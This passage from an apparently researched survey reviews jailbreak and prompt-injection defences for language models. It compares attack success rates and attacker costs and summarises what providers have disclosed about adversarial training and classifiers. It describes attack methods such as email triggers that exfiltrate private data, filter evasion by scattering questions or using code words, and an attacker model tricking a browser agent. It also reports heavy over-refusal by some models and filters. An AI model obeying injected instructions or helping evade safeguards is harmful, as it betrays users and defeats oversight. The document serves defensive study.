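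The newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against both attacks that Franco ran in full. Part of the difference may be due to the newer language model Franco used to attack Fable 5.1. That cannot easily explain everything, since TAP's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Robustness seems to have improved in that area while getting worse in others.

Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the prompts in the two full runs, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP succeeded about 10% of the time. Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against TAP therefore came from not answering. Franco sent only harmful requests, so the study does not measure whether Fable 5 also refuses harmless ones.

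### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that hardening a model can be worthwhile even if attackers can still break it. Attackers have limited time and money, and some will give up if a jailbreak costs more than the answer is worth. Security engineers have long rated systems by the work needed to break them. *Risk Under Pressure* applies this idea to chatbots and argues that defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

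Its measure is the average computation an attack needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives this in trillions of arithmetic operations for GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates, measured on 200 HarmBench requests. A dash means the attack did not reach 50% success within ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before fine-tuning | 59 | 11 | 9 |
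| after training on example answers | – | – | 52 |
| after training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| after final reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The absolute figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's cost formula. One pass through the 8-billion-parameter judge would take about 32 trillion operations by that formula, which is more than several of the totals in the table. Comparisons between models under the same attack are probably more reliable.

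Fine-tuning Tulu 3 on example answers made the template attack nearly six times as expensive, but later training, which also targeted other qualities, undid about three-fifths of that gain. The extra safety training for Qwen3 used reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. It made PAIR 43% and the template attack 16% more expensive, but GCG became cheaper, and its success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to the training prompts, which looked nothing like GCG's suffixes.

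None of these models had been trained against GCG, but GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each, a small fraction of its usual budget. *Risk Under Pressure* also leaves out adaptive attacks, which it predicts would make the models look less robust.

GCG needs 20 times as much computing to break the larger Qwen2.5 model as the smaller one, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance to attack. The template attack needs only 2.8 times as much computing on the larger model.

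An attacker will choose whichever attack is cheapest and reuse it where possible. Let S be the cost of finding attack a, n the number of requests it works on, and u the cost of using it once. The cost of one harmful answer is then roughly

$$C \;=\; \min_{a}\left(\frac{S_a}{n_a} + u_a\right)$$

Adversarial training against GCG makes GCG more expensive, but it limits the attacker only if every cheaper attack also becomes more expensive. For R2D2, the cost of GCG rose enormously, but the template with an example still works on 90% of requests and takes one query each time. Now that someone has devised the template, anyone can copy it, so the cheapest successful attack costs about as much as a single query.

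The Purple Problem gives a rough estimate of the cost to an attacker who keeps using GCG. After adversarial training, GCG needed more steps and longer suffixes against LLaMA, which increased computing at most 14-fold if the number of candidates per step stayed the same. A suffix takes 12 A100-hours on average, which costs about $24. If it works on 260 of the 285 test questions, it would cost about nine cents per answer.

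The defenders' case is stronger for attacks that need a person. If someone has to spend 17 minutes on each answer from a latently trained model, producing thousands of abusive messages becomes slow and expensive. That delay would hardly discourage a person who wants one set of instructions for a weapon. A modest increase in the time an attack takes therefore protects mainly against harms that depend on volume, and only until someone turns a successful conversation into a template.

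Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computing than anyone has, as in cryptography, but they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. They test whether a defence can be broken at all. A provider deciding whether to pay for adversarial training also has to consider who would make the effort to break it, because a defence that fails Nasr and colleagues' test may still stop casual users.

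Making an attack require more attempts is also more useful to a provider that can monitor its users. If an attack needs hundreds of attempts through an API, the provider may notice the pattern and close the account, but it has no such chance when a copied template works the first time. With an open model, the attacker can make those attempts in private and pays only for the computing.

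## What providers have disclosed since mid-2023

Since GCG appeared, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported training a released product on automatically generated attacks. The most detailed reports about training the model itself concern prompt injection, while the best-documented defence against jailbreaks is a separate filter. None of these reports describes running GCG or another gradient-based attack during the training of a released model, and none gives the cost of generating the attacks used for training.

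By mid-2023, OpenAI and Meta had documented training on attacks that people wrote. The main change since then is that providers also document attacks written by language models. The table lists the reports that explain where the attacks came from.

| Provider and product | Threat | Trained component | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Jailbreaks | Chatbot | People and language models |
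| Microsoft, Phi-3 (2024) | Jailbreaks | Chatbot | A red team, over several rounds |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Jailbreaks | Separate filters | Language models |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Prompt injection | Model | Language models and a search over random tokens |
| OpenAI, Atlas browser agent (2025) | Prompt injection | Model | A language model trained to attack |
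| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome (2025–2026) | Prompt injection | Model and filters | Automated attackers, people and monitoring |

### Meta and Microsoft

According to Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3, people wrote most of the safety data, as they had for Llama 2, but Meta also added attacks generated by language models. Some came from Rainbow Teaming, a method that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues had published that February. The method keeps a grid of prompts in which each cell stands for one type of harm and one style of attack, such as role-play. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit a chosen cell, the target model answers it, and a judge model determines whether the new prompt should replace the one already in the cell.

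Rainbow Teaming's grid keeps the search from settling on a single trick, as Perez and colleagues' question-writer did when it kept asking about invisibility. Samvelyan and colleagues reported success rates above 90% on every model they tested, and found that fine-tuning a model on the prompts made it safer. Meta used Rainbow Teaming as one of several sources for Llama 3, so readers cannot tell from that model's safety results how much the method contributed.

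In the same month, Microsoft described a "break-fix" cycle for Phi-3, its family of small open models. A red team attacked one version of the model, the developers prepared new training data to address the weaknesses it found, and the red team then attacked the retrained model. The attacks therefore adapted to the model as it changed, as adversarial training requires, but they came from a red team between rounds of retraining, not from an algorithm at every training step.

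### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of training a released model on automatically generated attacks. In its main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email. The email contains text, called a trigger, that tells the model to send the attacker private information from the conversation, such as a passport number.

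The attacker cannot see the conversation, so the trigger has to work on many different ones. Let x be the trigger, uᵢ the user's side of conversation i and dᵢ the private information in it. M is the model's output, and A is 1 if the output sends dᵢ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{x}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A\big(M(u_i, d_i, x),\, d_i\big)$$

This is the inner problem of the min-max formula, with one attack shared across N conversations. Shi and colleagues approached it with three searches:

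- In the actor-critic attack, one language model writes triggers and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the forbidden call.
- TAP, adapted from the jailbreak of that name, needs only Gemini's replies. It measures how many edits separate a reply from the forbidden call and pursues the triggers that come closest.
- Beam search starts from a plain instruction and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that make the forbidden call more likely.

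Beam search is similar to GCG but uses no gradients. In preliminary tests it was more efficient than GCG at finding triggers that worked across different prompts, so Google DeepMind's researchers stopped evaluating GCG. They had access to Gemini's gradients but apparently chose not to use them because the simpler search did better.

The researchers then gave the successful triggers as examples to a language model, which wrote thousands of new ones in varied styles and scenarios. To obtain correct responses, they repeated each successful attack with a warning added to the prompt. They kept the response only if the model had ignored the injected instruction and done what the user asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs of attacks and responses by supervised fine-tuning, and did further adversarial training by reinforcement learning.

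The table compares the result with Gemini 2.0, which had no such defence. Each figure is the percentage success rate of the best trigger found against that model. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not through the calendar tool.

| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
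| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points. Beam search accounts for 60% of the total fall. For the two attacks written in ordinary language, the average success rate dropped only from 91% to 62%. The training therefore nearly stopped attacks that used strings of random tokens, even with a tool not covered in training, but left fluent attacks fairly effective.

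The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a newer and more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably made fluent attacks harder to stop, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's instructions. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data would have isolated the effect.

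Shi and colleagues also ran 1,799 stored prompts, with triggers optimised on Gemini 2.0, against both Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often than the stored prompts did, and Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without testing these new attacks.

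In the hardest case, TAP with the calendar tool, a prompt instruction not to reveal private information helped more than adversarial training. The attack success rate was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the instruction, 94.6% for the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5 with it. The instruction needs no training, but it could stop a user from deliberately sharing private information with someone they trust.

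Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training need not noticeably reduce a model's general ability. Their main published evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, and matched other leading models. It might have scored higher without the adversarial data, but Google kept that data in Gemini's training mixture, which suggests that any loss was small enough to accept.

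### OpenAI's trained attacker

In November 2024 OpenAI published a paper on a red-teaming method that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to find effective and varied attacks, including prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) goes further and describes training a released product on attacks found automatically. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user.

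OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the model can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The model can revise and retest the draft several times. In one example, the attacking model wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

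OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the Atlas agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. It has released one of these versions to all Atlas users. This is adversarial training in the full sense. A magazine reported similar training for ChatGPT in March 2023, but here OpenAI itself describes the method, and the threat is prompt injection.

The post lists "white-box access to our models" among the advantages that OpenAI hopes to use fully in the long term. The privileged access it describes using is to the agent's private reasoning, not its gradients, so the phrase is weak evidence that OpenAI used a gradient-based attack like GCG. The post shows that OpenAI trained a released product against automatically generated attacks, but OpenAI does not report how often attacks succeeded before and after training, how many it used, or what they cost.

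For jailbreaks, OpenAI has published results without a comparable description of its method. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits "new robustness safety training techniques". OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for cyber-attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

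"New robustness safety training techniques" could mean training against a live attacker, better examples of refusals, or more reasoning before an answer. The techniques are as unspecified as the hardening that providers mentioned in 2023, although a measured result now accompanies them. OpenAI is more specific about GPT-5.6. Its automated red-teaming found jailbreaks that worked on many requests, and the company extended the safeguards around the model to cover them.

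### Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks

In its most detailed work on jailbreaks, Anthropic trained filters and left the chatbot unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for the user's prompt and one for the chatbot's reply. They were meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers start from a "constitution", a list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests and replies on both kinds of topic. Software then translates and paraphrases them or disguises them with known jailbreaks. The model also uses descriptions of jailbreaking techniques to write new attacks, some spread over several turns. The researchers train both filters on the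 results, together with harmless text.

In this procedure, the attacking model works from known techniques and does not learn from the attacks that get past the current filter, so the method resembles Peng and colleagues' generated variants more than a worst-case search. However, a GCG suffix cannot act directly on the output filter, which receives only the reply, and Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that this filter mitigates.

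Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get the prototype to answer all ten target questions. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None found a method that produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product.

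A later version aimed at chemical weapons was practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Running the filters increased the computation the chatbot needed by 23.7%. No large group of people attacked this version, so the evidence for its robustness is weaker than for the prototype's.

A sample of prompts from the red-teaming exercise allows a rough comparison of safety training and filters. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training, 14% on the ordinary safety-trained model and 0.5% on that model with both filters added. The 16% figure is low, probably because participants had reworded questions until the answers were no longer very harmful. They had also designed the prompts to get past filters, so the sample does not measure how well safety training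 works against other jailbreaks.

Anthropic replaced this design a year later. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the original filters. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the chatbot reassemble it. They could also tell the chatbot to use code words in its reply, which made the reply look harmless when a filter checked it without the instruction. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

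The new filter reads the reply together with the prompt. To reduce its cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe, a very small classifier that reuses the activations the chatbot has already computed. At token t, with activations hₜ from all layers, it estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t \;=\; \sigma\big(w^{\top}h_t + b\big)$$

A probe computes a weighted sum, using weights and a constant set in training, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe is calculated to need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger filter examines the conversation, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. About 5.5% of traffic went to the larger filter.

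In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The computing figures are percentages of the original design's computing use.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Computing | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
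| Filter reading prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the original design added about 23.7% to the chatbot's computing, the last system would add less than 1%. The improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in computing. The last system had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate it would have had about 3.7, but the difference could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate, which is stronger evidence that the newer designs are better.

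The groups of attackers differed, though, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with both a small and a large filter, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Anthropic's training against prompt injection

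In November 2025, Anthropic reported training Claude itself to resist prompt injection. During reinforcement learning, it showed Claude injections hidden in simulated web pages and rewarded the model for refusing to follow them. It tested the result with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each scenario. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the latest safeguards, which included filters that scan web content.

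Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a later announcement of its browser agent, lists the sources of the attacks as the company's automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library used to train later models and filters. The process combines adversarial training with patching, since the company looks for new attacks itself and also learns from those that others have tried.

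By then Anthropic's original test had become too easy, as no attack succeeded against its newest models. In a replacement test, stronger attacks from professional red-teamers had a success rate of 17.6% against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, before other safeguards were added. With filters on web content and a further check on each action, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

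The older model, Opus 4.5 with its November 2025 safeguards, had an attack success rate of 1.4% on the November test and 16.7% on its replacement. The two tests used different scoring and settings, but much of the gap probably comes from the newer test's stronger attacks. The low rates for Opus 5 may rise similarly once red-teamers have had time to study it.

### How comparable the figures are

Success rates for prompt injection also depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

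$$P_k \;=\; 1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%. Attempts are therefore not independent, and nearly every attack seems to fail in some scenarios, but a persistent attacker still succeeds far more often than the single-attempt rate suggests.

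Attack success also depends on the type of product. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported in its system card that no attacks succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Gray Swan's test allows some comparison between companies. After 15 attempts, attacks had succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported training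 against automatically generated prompt injections, so that disclosure alone does not predict how robust a model will be. However, OpenAI's report concerned the agent in Atlas, and GPT-5.6 may not have had the same training.

None of these prompt injection figures shows how well a model resists jailbreaks. A model should respond to a prompt injection by carrying on with an honest user's task, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the model has to judge whether the request itself is harmful. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that refused every harmful request could still obey an injected instruction to forward an email, because that instruction is harmless in itself. A model can also learn to ignore instructions in emails without getting better at refusing harmful requests from its user.

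The difference also helps explain why providers publish more about training against prompt injection. A program can check whether an injected prompt made the model send a passport number, whereas judging a jailbreak requires a definition of harm and a grader that applies it correctly. Training against prompt injection is also simpler because the user's original request determines the correct response. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent to the Gemini results would be attack success rates for a chatbot with and without adversarial training, measured using new attacks and with its filters switched off.

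Published jailbreak results often measure the combined effect of several protections. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt on Claude's website than when accessed through software without them. A low jailbreak success rate on the website would therefore reflect those instructions as well as the model's training.

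### GCG and the missing costs

Google DeepMind is the only provider in these reports that says it tried GCG while preparing attacks for a released model, and it dropped the method before building the training set. Training on beam search attacks may have given Gemini some of the robustness that training on GCG would have, since both methods produce strings of meaningless tokens. New beam searches almost always failed on Gemini 2.5, which is consistent with that explanation. It is uncertain whether the model would also resist a search that used its gradients, and the tests concerned private data rather than harmful answers.

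The reports include a few cost figures, but none for adversarial training. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful trigger against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost an attacker less than $10. In the email scenario, beam search found its best trigger after 12,519 queries, about a twentieth of the forward passes in a standard GCG attack, though each query covered a much longer text. At $10 each, a thousand such triggers would cost $10,000, and a language model could then write thousands of variants cheaply. The researchers do not report how many triggers they used, or how much computing the variants and the training required.

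Sharma and colleagues paid participants $95,000 in total, and the 23.7% they report is the overhead of running the filters. Neither figure includes generating the training data. OpenAI says its attacker uses a lot of computing but does not give an amount. Judging from these examples, large providers can probably afford to train against automatic attacks, at least those generated by language models, but the disclosures are not enough to compare the cost with that of patching.

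### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to disclose some of this information, though mostly to regulators. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them adversarially. Their technical documentation must describe these tests in detail, along with changes to the model such as alignment and fine-tuning, and the amount of computing used to train it. These requirements seem to cover descriptions of adversarial training, but the Act does not require providers to train on the attacks they find or to report the cost of the attacks separately.

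Under the EU's AI Act, providers give documentation on their models to the AI Office or national authorities when asked, and the Act protects trade secrets in it. Providers also publish a summary of the training content, intended largely to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send safety reports on their models to the AI Office. They publish summaries of those reports only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out details that would weaken their defences or reveal commercial secrets.
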